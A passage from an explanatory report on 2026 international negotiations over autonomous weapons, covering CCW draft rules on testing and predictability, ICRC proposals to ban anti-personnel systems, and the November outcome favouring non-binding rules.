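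Some general rules in the December draft would still affect owners. The draft would forbid using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. No weapon could meet that standard if owners had to anticipate every conceivable trick, so states would need to decide which kinds of deception the rule covers. The draft also calls for testing, limits on the area and duration of an attack, and investigation of incidents that may have broken the law.

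The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on a later draft, from July, which called for testing in "realistic and variable" environments and for weapons whose decisions people can trace and explain. The ICRC supported these rules but wanted two more. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would have made Alpha's sentry guns illegal regardless of the countermeasure used against them. The other would limit the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Under this limit, a weapon could still mistake a civilian truck for a tank, but an enemy would have fewer kinds of target to imitate.

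Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to begin negotiating a treaty. In November the 128 states in the underlying weapons convention agreed only to draft rules, which may not be binding, by the end of 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. But the convention's members decide by consensus, the United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.
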